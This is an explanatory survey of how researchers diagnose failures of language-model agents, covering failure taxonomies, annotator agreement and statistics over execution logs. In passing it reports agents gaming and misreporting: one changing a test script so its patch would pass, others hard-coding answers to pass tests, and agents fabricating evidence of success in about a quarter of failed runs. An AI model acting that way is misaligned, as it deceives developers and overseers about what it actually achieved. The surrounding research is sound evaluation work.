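# How researchers diagnose failures of language-model agents: manual taxonomies and automated log analysis

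## What an agent's record contains and what a diagnosis must say

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or searching the web, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Failure diagnosis means working out what went wrong and where from the record of an unsuccessful attempt. Most of the field's datasets date from 2025 and 2026, but much of its vocabulary comes from the older engineering study of dependable computers.

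### The agent and its record

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model instructions and tools, executes the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back for the next turn. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can make a large difference. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 34% of a set of command-line tasks under one scaffold and 45% under another.

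A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one attempt. It consists of steps, and according to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, each step holds four kinds of information: the model's written reasoning, the action it proposes, the action the system carries out, and what the environment returns. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, say the log should also include everything the agent received before it started, its final submission, and the grader's decision on that submission. The starting inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each have added instructions.

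A case study by Zhao and colleagues shows what such a record looks like. The case comes from Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution. In the case study, GPT-5, running in a scaffold named Terminus2, had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks.

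At step 2 the agent searched for the repository and issued `cd`, the command that changes the current folder. The terminal printed nothing, and the agent carried on as though it were inside the repository, but it was still in a folder called `/app`. At step 6 it ran two git commands to set up a branch, again got no output, and started on the site. It wrote every page in steps 7 to 22 without an error message. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished work, and git returned an error because the folder was not a git repository.

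The lack of output at step 2 was misleading because `cd` also prints nothing when it works. The published command, which moves to the folder containing the first search result, suggests how the mistake may have happened. If the search finds nothing, the shell resolves the empty result to the current folder, and `cd` succeeds without changing folders.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

Terminal-Bench grades only the final state of the environment. A run passes if the tests pass, and intermediate steps earn no credit. The website run failed, and it would have received the same mark if GPT-5 had known nothing about git, the environment had lacked a required program, or the tests had been wrong.

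A faulty test can make an agent appear to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Researchers who took the original failures at face value would have looked for weaknesses that the model mostly did not have.

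Failures also differ in how bad they are and how close the agent came to succeeding. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire git branch. *AgentLens* (2026) compares coding runs with known good solution paths and classes 54.9% of the failing runs as partial failures that stayed fairly close to such a path. The other 45.1% went off track earlier or more completely.

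Like a failure, a pass doesn't show how the agent reached that result. The log analysis in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found agents that had hard-coded plausible-looking answers to pass the tests. *AgentLens* calls successful runs with poor process scores "Lucky Passes".

Anthropic recommends scoring outcomes rather than checking for a prescribed sequence of actions, since agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. But developers need more than a fair score to repair an agent.

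### Three true descriptions of one run

"Wrong directory", "no verification" and "git error" all accurately describe the website run. "Wrong directory" describes its state from step 2 onwards. "No verification" means that the agent kept building without checking its current folder, which one short command would have printed. "Git error" refers to the message at step 23.

Different diagnoses lead to different repairs. An engineer who sees only "git error" might get the agent to create a new repository in `/app`, which would remove the message but leave the site outside its intended repository. "No verification" suggests instructing the agent to check before building. "Wrong directory" might prompt a change to the scaffold so that it displays the current folder at every turn.

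Dependability engineers have long had separate terms for such descriptions. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the website run, the failure is a final state that does not satisfy the tests. The error is the mismatch between the folder the agent was in and the folder its plan required. This error was latent, meaning that no message had signalled it, until step 23.

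The fault is harder to name. It could be the search that found nothing, the agent's inference that no output meant success, or a scaffold that didn't show the agent the current folder. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so someone has to judge which cause to name. They add that the failure of one component acts as a fault in the next, so a chain of causes can have several defensible starting points. Not all agent researchers use these definitions. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome.

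### Symptom, origin and decisive step

The symptom is the point where a fault becomes visible, and the origin is the earlier point where it entered the run. Here the origin is step 2 and the symptom is step 23. Most of the work between them is done well but in the wrong place. Rafi (2026) notes in *FALAT* that later actions may look incorrect only because they depend on an earlier corrupted state, so one cannot judge the steps independently of each other.

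Even the step where the symptom first appears is uncertain. Git normally prints its "not a git repository" message for the two commands at step 6 as well, so the blank reply there is odd. The published excerpt may have left something out, or the scaffold may have missed text on the terminal screen. If the message did appear at step 6, the first visible symptom came 17 steps earlier than labeled. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a different convention and place the symptom at the step that delivers the failing output as final, or at the end of the run.

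The decisive step is the one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the formal version. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new trajectory τₜ. Step t is decisive if

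Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0,

and where several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

By this definition, step 2 is presumably decisive in the website run, since a correct `cd` would have put all the later work in the right place. This is not certain, because Zhao and colleagues picked step 2 by reading the whole run in hindsight rather than by correcting the step and running the agent again. They also judged the run unrecoverable by step 6, but they mean only that they observed no recovery after that point, and they say this does not prove recovery impossible. In principle, the agent could have moved the finished pages into the repository at step 22.

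The step where an error originates can also differ from the decisive step. Wang and colleagues found runs in which a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the step that human annotators had marked as decisive merely acted on it. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds another definition, the "critical failure step", which is the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Because these definitions differ, two papers can name different steps in the same run without either misreading it. In one multi-agent run, Zhang's annotators marked a mistake that the system later recovered from by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-handling one, while Barke and colleagues chose a later step involving an invented file path.

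### Category, location, explanation

A diagnosis can supply a category ("skipped verification"), a location ("step 2") or an explanation ("the agent took the empty output of `cd` as proof that it had moved, and built the site in the wrong folder"). Some supply all three. Barke and colleagues' automated system returns a step, a category and a short rationale, and keeps a log of the evidence behind them. Zhang and colleagues' human annotations consist of the responsible agent, the step and a reason in plain language.

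Categories make runs countable, but they compress a great deal. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and then traced where each fault had entered. They found 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A better verifier would have needed to check something different in each group. (A language model did this annotation, and the study has no human agreement figures, so the exact split deserves less trust than the variety.)

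An engineer can use a location to decide where to look or where to restart the run, but not what to change there. For example, "step 2" could refer equally well to a badly written search command or a careless reading of its result. An explanation can distinguish these errors, but it is the hardest of the three to check. It usually makes a causal claim, and a fluent account of the wrong cause is hard to tell from a correct one.

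### Claims about many runs and claims about one

A population-level claim concerns how often something happens across many runs, for example which kind of failure is most common or whether a new scaffold has made it rarer. An instance-level claim concerns what happened in one run. An engineer needs this kind of claim to fix that run, and a company needs it to find out why its agent refunded the wrong customer. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7 across 1,184 failed runs, mostly by models from 2025. This population-level finding is not evidence that step 2 was decisive in the website run.

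A count of failures across many runs can be accurate even when many of the labels on individual runs are wrong. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs skipped verification, and that an annotator misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 60 others. The total is still correct at 300, but one in five flagged runs has a false label. The count can be used to compare two scaffolds as long as the errors keep cancelling out, but correcting or retraining an agent on each label as if it were true would be reckless.

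Some questions don't require knowing how often a failure occurs. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may delete databases. A safety evaluation may need only a few confirmed incidents, and since a person can easily check each suspected deletion, the search should above all avoid missing any.

Both kinds of claim depend on annotators using labels in the same way, and the usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa. It compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

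κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so observed agreement is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree with probability 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

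The correction for chance agreement matters most when a label is rare. Two annotators who each apply a label to 10% of runs will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Kappa compares two annotators at a time, so Barke and colleagues, who had three, computed it for each pair and reported a mean of 0.89 on 30 failed runs. This high value is good evidence that the three applied their definitions alike, but weaker evidence that they found the true causes, since people who share a mistaken assumption also agree.

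### Four ways to get from records to diagnoses

Some researchers hold that people must read runs themselves and build the categories from what they find. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises reading a sample when there are too many runs to read. Others compute measurements from the logs, such as run length or the number of failed commands, expecting them to reveal patterns across thousands of runs that a reader of single runs would miss. Others have language models read the runs, because a model can apply written definitions to far more runs than a human team can. Some put finding the step where the error began ahead of naming the type of failure, because they think a single early decision among dozens or hundreds of steps may have introduced the error that made the run fail, a view set out in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

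## Building failure taxonomies by reading runs

Researchers read runs by hand mainly because a program that searches logs can count only what it was written to find. They draw their categories from the runs, because with categories fixed beforehand they would find the faults they expected and might miss others. The result is usually a failure taxonomy, an organised set of failure modes (recurring ways in which runs go wrong) with definitions that other people can apply.

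Reading runs can reveal faults that few people would have thought to count. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose patch for the web framework Django failed a test script. The agent changed the script instead of the patch, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage". *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes agents that had to look up a company that was missing from a database. The correct answer was zero, but some agents used a company with a similar name instead. Faults like these may not trigger an error message, so someone has to notice and describe them before a program can search for more cases.

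Roig first tried using language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, to analyse runs. The models returned plausible patterns and cited particular runs, but their findings did not always hold up when people checked them. Roig then analysed 900 runs by hand. This was in 2025, and newer models may well be better at the task.

### An early study of 120 runs

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, took 40 runs from each of three software-repair agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands). They converted the logs into a common format with 2,822 iterations, each consisting of a thought, an action and a result.

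They then labelled how about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring parts fit together, checking whether an action carries out the thought before it and whether the next thought takes the result into account. They started without a list of labels and developed them while reading, including "misalignment" (the action does not follow from the thought) and "no influence" (the agent disregards a result).

Misalignment was rare, but more common in failed runs. For OpenHands, it affected 3.5% of thought–action pairs in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. In one RepairAgent run, the agent had a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty fix by mistake. The run continued to iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6.

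Of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, 12 contained at least one misalignment, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. Part of this gap is probably due to length, since failed runs averaged 40 iterations and successful ones 22, giving the failed runs more chances for a misalignment. Bouzenia and Pradel claim only an association between misalignment and failure. They also concede that their labels are partly subjective and that a random sample can miss rare but important patterns.

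### Grounded theory, step by step

Several later studies use grounded theory, a method for social research that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in their 1967 book *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. The researcher starts without a hypothesis and builds categories by repeatedly comparing pieces of the material.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied it to systems in which several agents work together by exchanging messages. In one of these systems, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company, including a chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer. The study produced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

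They began with theoretical sampling, which means choosing material for its variety rather than to represent a population. They collected 150 runs from five systems with different structures (HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT) on two kinds of task, programming and mathematics.

The next step is open coding, in which the reader goes through a run and writes a short description of each thing that goes wrong, in words close to the record. For the website run in the previous section, an open code at step 2 might be "takes the empty output of `cd` as proof that it moved". Barke and colleagues used the same method and had their annotators record the step number and a reason for the failure with each code.

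In constant comparison, the reader compares each new case with earlier ones and decides whether they are the same kind of failure. Suppose another agent sees "0 tests run" and reports that all tests passed. The reader could group this with the `cd` case under "treats the absence of an error as success", or keep the two separate because one concerns folders and the other concerns testing. The final taxonomy depends on many such decisions. Readers record their reasons in memos, which later help them write the definitions.

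Researchers stop reading at saturation, the point where further runs add no new categories. Reaching saturation doesn't guarantee that a taxonomy is complete, because a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 22% chance of being absent from 150 runs picked at random. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy, MAST, is exhaustive.

Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the 150 runs, for a total of more than 120 person-hours. The runs averaged over 15,000 lines of text. If the experts divided the runs among themselves, 120 hours would allow 48 minutes per run, or about five lines a second. They must have skimmed much of the text unless they spent far more than 20 hours each. Skimming is reasonable where a log consists largely of code and repeated messages, but it means the experts may not have studied every step.

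The experts then tested whether people could apply the categories consistently. In each of three rounds, three of them independently labelled the same five runs and met to settle their disagreements. They rewrote definitions and added, merged, or removed categories. The discussions alone took about 10 hours. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

In a further round, annotators applied the unchanged definitions to OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that had not been used to build the taxonomy, and kappa was 0.79. I put more weight on this figure than on the earlier ones, because the earlier rounds were meant to bring the same three people into agreement.

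### The 14 modes of MAST

MAST's 14 modes fall into three groups. The percentages below are the published ones.

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | Breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Redoes finished steps without need | 15.7% |
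| | Loss of conversation history | Drops recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
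| | Information withholding | Does not pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Ends before meeting the objectives | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
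| | Incorrect verification | Checks, but does so inadequately | 9.1% |

These figures add up to 100% even though one run can show several failure modes, so they must be shares of all labels rather than of runs. If runs had three different labels on average, step repetition, at 15.7% of labels, would occur in about 47% of runs.

The percentages come from a larger set of 1,642 runs rather than the 150 that the experts read. A language model labelled most of these 1,642 runs using the finished definitions. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages reflect agents from 2024 and early 2025.

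The verification modes cover failures like one in ChatDev, which wrote an unusable chess program. Its reviewing agents confirmed that the code compiled, but no agent checked it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues saw many such superficial checks, even when the prompt included instructions to check thoroughly.

### 720 person-hours on failed repairs

Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of how much work careful reading takes. They compared three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from Python projects. For each one, a tool must write a patch that passes the project's tests. Two of the tools were agents that choose their own actions, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages.

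Two doctoral students, each with more than seven years of Python experience, first read 50 OpenHands runs and drew up nine preliminary categories. This pilot took about 100 person-hours. Four annotators then examined 150 failed cases from all three tools, with two people coding each case independently. For every failure, they recorded its mode, the step where it emerged, its cause and its effect.

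The second stage took about 620 person-hours, or roughly four hours per case, two for each reader. That is more than twice the time per run that the MAST figures suggest. The annotators settled most disagreements in pairs. Fewer than 8% of cases went to a group discussion, where a senior author made the final decision.

They found 342 failures in the 150 cases and sorted them into nine categories and 25 subcategories. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.77. This is lower than MAST's 0.88 but more reliable, because it is based on 150 cases instead of a handful.

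The tools had similar overall pass rates, between 49% and 53%, but the detailed taxonomy showed differences in how they failed. Just over half of Agentless's failed cases contained an error in finding the right place in the code. For the two agents, about half of the failed cases contained an error in the later loop of testing and revising, a stage that Agentless lacks.

The annotators also judged what caused the failures, attributing about 65% to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to problems with the environment. One agent, faced with a bug in an option named "verbose", searched the code for that word and edited the wrong file.

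### When errors enter and how agents respond

Zhao and colleagues annotated runs by hand on a much larger scale by giving the annotators draft annotations to work from. Their data include 610 successful Terminal-Bench runs and the 1,184 failed ones already mentioned, with more than 63,000 steps in all. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each produced runs in three scaffolds.

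Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and listed supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each failed run and finalised every label. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels and was 0.83 for root causes. These values may somewhat overstate the method's reliability, since both people saw the same draft.

Each failed run received one root cause for its decisive error. Here the percentages really are shares of failed runs.

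| Group | Cause | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
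| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the domain or tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Has a reasonable plan but cannot carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Meets an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | Fits none of the above | 0.6% |

"Epistemic" here means that the agent misused information available to it. In one case, an agent running on Gemini had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`. Its first command began with `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, and failed because the shell could not find `sudo`. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder inside its home directory.

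The output of the agent's second command was evidence that it had just created the folder it thought it could not create. The command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, and a shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds. The output contained another error about `sudo`, which implied that `mkdir` had succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often by misusing information than by being incapable of the task. That conclusion depends heavily on classifying false premises as an epistemic failure. Someone could argue that checking an assumption is part of competence, and moving that one cause would reduce the epistemic group to 27.2% and raise the competence group to 63.5%. Unverified assumptions would still be the most common cause, and that finding is more useful to an engineer.

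The annotators also tracked what happened after the decisive error, which came at a median of step 7. Half of the failed runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. However, the median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was only one step, because many runs became unrecoverable as soon as the error occurred, while some stayed recoverable for a long time. A model that monitored runs in progress, without the annotators' hindsight, did far worse.

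At least one error also appeared in 71% of successful runs, so finding an error in a failed run does not by itself explain the failure. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). Among runs with such signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the run became unrecoverable in only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison slightly favors successful runs, because they never become unrecoverable and the agent has the whole run in which to respond.

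Only 18% of failed runs ended quickly after the point of no recovery. In another 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. Most of this fabrication started at or after the point of no recovery, which suggests it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

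### What the categories sort by

Two careful readers can describe the same fault but classify it differently, because taxonomies sort failures by different criteria. In MAST, the website run would probably be "no or incomplete verification", which describes the agent's behaviour. Under Zhao's causes, it would be a false premise, or perhaps an output misreading.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) read 142 failed runs, with 3,656 turns in total, and sorted them by where the interaction between agent and environment broke down. An exploration failure means that the agent did not gather the information it needed. One type is losing track of its current position, and agents in the file-system tasks often mistook which folder they were in. An exploitation failure means that the agent had the information but used it wrongly. A third group covers agents that ran out of turns or tokens.

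Song and colleagues chose this scheme because they wanted to repair the environment. They object to giving each failed task a single label such as "incorrect information retrieval", because the same label could mean that the agent misread a tool's output, failed to fetch a record or misunderstood the request. So they split each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed. For agents that lose track of their current folder, the fix was to make `cd` print the new location.

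Roig's four categories are tendencies that appear across tasks: acting without checking, substituting something plausible for missing data, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load. Irrelevant tables in a database misled even the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek V3.1, in 10 of 30 runs of one task. Such categories are more useful for predicting how a model will behave than for identifying which component to repair.

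In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classify failures in several ways rather than by a single principle. They collected 1,196 failure episodes from public discussions and code changes on GitHub, and another 397 from research papers. They labeled each GitHub episode with who or what was responsible, one of 65 failure types, the workflow stage and the capability involved.

Their example is a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the external service may have been down, or the service may have returned a malformed reply that the agent did not check. The symptom looks similar in each case, but the fix belongs in a different place. Labeling failures by stage can hide this difference. The largest cluster in the GitHub data contains 771 episodes in which an action went wrong during execution, and in 61% of them the responsibility lay outside the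 agent.

MAST mixes these principles. Most of its modes describe behaviour, but the category name "system design issues" assigns a cause. MAST puts step repetition in this category, but someone who attributes repetition to a weak underlying model would not. Cemri and colleagues defend the grouping by arguing that better organisation can prevent many such failures, and they tried some repairs to support this. They also acknowledge that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost it from the context.

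A failure taxonomy depends as much on the source of its material as on its sorting principle. According to Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The exact number is uncertain, since a check of 50 individual episodes matched the mapping in only 36. A large gap is still unsurprising, because Cemri and colleagues read conversations between agents, while developers on GitHub often report broken interfaces and services. A taxonomy that reaches saturation on one kind of record may therefore still miss failures found in another.

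Li and colleagues later tested their taxonomy on 69 failures from newer papers, and 68 fit without any changes to it. This is encouraging, but a taxonomy with 65 types, including some general ones for unclear cases, can fit most failures.

### How much depends on the readers

One objection to manual taxonomies is that other readers might have labelled the same runs differently. Liu and colleagues raise this objection and address it with a written codebook, two independent annotators per case and a fixed procedure for resolving disputes. Defenders of manual taxonomies accept that the first reading is subjective, but argue that definitions and agreement rounds make it repeatable.

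Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply because they report their poor initial agreement. In their pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and annotators disagreed about borderline cases and understood the finer categories differently. They then rewrote the codebook and added rules for telling neighbouring labels apart. In a later check, a second person labelled 230 failures without seeing the earlier labels, and kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. Better definitions probably account for much of the improvement, though the second annotator had also received separate training.

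Other teams give annotators more information. For *CodeTracer* (2026), each annotator read every run of the same task, had the reference solution, and could use the environment to check unclear cases. On a sample of 15% of the runs, two people agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. Barke and colleagues froze their definitions once new runs stopped producing new categories, then recoded the earlier runs using those definitions.

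Definitions help less when a fault leaves little evidence. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 of 800 runs by agents carrying out research tasks. They agreed more readily about faults with concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than about faults that required them to judge the agent's thinking. The researchers treat their findings about the second kind as less certain. An overall kappa can hide such differences in agreement.

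Agreement rounds also answer only part of the objection, because they test whether people can apply a list of categories, not whether a different group would have drawn up the same list. Testing that would require a second group to start again from the same runs. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) comes close, but uses a language model instead of a second group. The model's categories covered at least 70% of a human-made list on each of three datasets, which suggests that much of such a list comes from the runs and not only from the people who read them.

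## Computing statistics over execution logs

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs with a program that applies fixed rules to every step. One person would need roughly nine years of full-time work to read that many runs at the pace of Liu's annotators, who each spent about two hours on a case. Once someone has written the rules, applying them to another thousand runs takes almost no extra work.

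People who favour this approach also value it because a fixed rule gives the same result every time, and anyone who doubts the result can inspect the rule. For this reason, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) built the rule-based tool TraceProbe in *What Resolve Rate Hides*. They left language-model labels out of their main results because such labels may change whenever the model or the prompt does.

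Large samples also let researchers compare runs of the same task. A person looking at a single failed run of 60 steps can't tell whether 60 is a lot for that task, but can quickly compute the answer from runs by 19 agents.

### Making logs comparable

Scaffolds record their runs in different formats, so researchers first have to convert the logs to a common one. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three coding agents and had to write a separate parser for each. OpenHands and SWE-agent store runs as structured data with different fields, while Prometheus writes a plain text log. The parsers convert each run into a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. In OpenHands logs, an identifier links each tool call to its result. For Prometheus, the parser assumes that each output belongs to the most recent action before it, which could be wrong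 if two commands ran at once.

Small differences in format can distort a count. According to Shu and colleagues, Claude Code may split one model reply across several log entries, while OpenCode keeps it in one place. A program that counted entries would therefore overstate Claude Code's activity. TraceProbe also rewrites file paths relative to the repository, so it can recognise the same file in two runs that used different working folders. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to agree on standard log formats, which would make much of this conversion unnecessary.

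Even after conversion, studies may count steps differently. Majgaonkar and colleagues count a thought, an action and a result as three steps. By their count, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet averaged about 161 steps on SWE-bench Verified. Mehtiyev and Assunção report a median of 56 for the same combination.

### Turning a run into a string of symbols

The next stage replaces each step with a symbol. Earlier schemes, including one by Bouzenia and Pradel, encoded only the agent's action. Mehtiyev and Assunção also encode the environment's response, so a clean edit and an edit that breaks the file get different symbols. A program assigns their 13 symbols by matching text patterns in the action and the response.

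| Kind of step | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Locating code | Lb: opens a whole file; Lt: reads selected lines; a third symbol marks a search |
| Patching | P: clean edit; Ps: edit followed by a syntax error; Pi: edit followed by an import error; Pr: new edit to a file already edited |
| Validating | Vp: test run without errors; Vf: test failure; Ve: runtime error; Vr: script that reproduces the bug |
| Other | E: sets up the environment; G: anything general, such as `cd`, `pwd` or submitting |

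Suppose an agent has to fix a program that misreads dates:

| Step | What happens | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to the project folder | G |
| 2 | Opens all of `dates.py` | Lb |
| 3 | Runs `reproduce_bug.py`, which shows the wrong date | Vr |
| 4 | Reads lines 40 to 60 of `dates.py` | Lt |
| 5 | Edits `dates.py` but leaves out a bracket | Ps |
| 6 | Edits `dates.py` again | Pr |
| 7 | Runs the tests, and one fails | Vf |
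| 8 | Edits `dates.py` a third time | Pr |
| 9 | Runs the tests, and all pass | Vp |
| 10 | Submits the patch | G |

The run becomes the string G Lb Vr Lt Ps Pr Vf Pr Vp G, from which a program can compute features. The agent took four steps before its first edit, spent three of its ten steps on editing and another three on validation, and caused one syntax error. The final stage compares such features between successful and failed runs.

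The string doesn't show why the agent made each edit or whether the tests in step 9 covered the original bug. If those tests didn't cover it, the run could have this same string and still fail the benchmark's own tests.

### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção took their runs from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. The 19 agents combine eight scaffolds with 14 models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent attempted all or nearly all of the 500 tasks once. Of these tasks, 55 were solved by no agent, 29 by every agent, and the remaining 416 (the contested tasks) by some but not all.

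For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than the same agent's successful runs. The gap ranged from 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. The two groups still overlapped a great deal. For OpenHands with GPT-5, a randomly chosen failed run would be longer than a randomly chosen successful one only about 62% of the time.

Majgaonkar and colleagues had also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 12.6% and 82.5%, in a study of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. They suggested that stopping runs early might save computation on those that would fail anyway.

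Comparing runs within a task gives the opposite result. For each contested task, Mehtiyev and Assunção averaged the lengths of failed and successful runs separately. Across the 416 tasks, failed runs averaged 39.6 steps, 10% fewer than the 44.0 for successful runs. Successful runs were longer on average in 263 of the tasks (63%).

### How task difficulty reverses the result

Both results can be true of the same data, as a small invented case shows. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one:

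| Task | Successful runs | Their average length | Failed runs | Their average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 20 steps | 10 | 15 steps |
| Hard | 10 | 60 steps | 90 | 50 steps |
| Both together | 100 | 24 steps | 100 | 46.5 steps |

On each task, the failed runs are shorter on average, but they are longer when the two tasks are pooled. The pooled average is (90 × 20 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 24 for successes and (10 × 15 + 90 × 50) / 100 = 46.5 for failures. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the failures come from the hard task, where every run is long, and most of the successes come from the easy one.

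In the real data, too, all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, although the correlation was weak for some. An agent's failed runs are therefore longer at least partly because it fails more often on tasks that take longer anyway. Majgaonkar and colleagues did not control for this, so their data give little support for stopping a run merely because it is long.

Comparing runs within a task has a similar weakness, because it does not control for the agent's ability. Suppose a strong agent always takes 50 steps on a task and solves it, while a weak agent always takes 40 and fails. The successful runs are longer, but ten more steps might not help the weak agent. On a contested task, stronger agents tend to produce the successes, and they may take longer because they read more code and run more tests.

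Controlling for both the task and the agent requires repeated attempts at the same task by the same agent. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten attempts by one open model at each of 500 tasks. They measured how long each run had become after one, three, five and ten turns. These lengths ranked a failed run above a successful one with a frequency of 0.502 to 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. Features computed from whole runs, including message lengths and the number of errors and repetitions, reached 0.656. The logs therefore contain some information about why one attempt fails and another succeeds, but much less than a pooled comparison would suggest.

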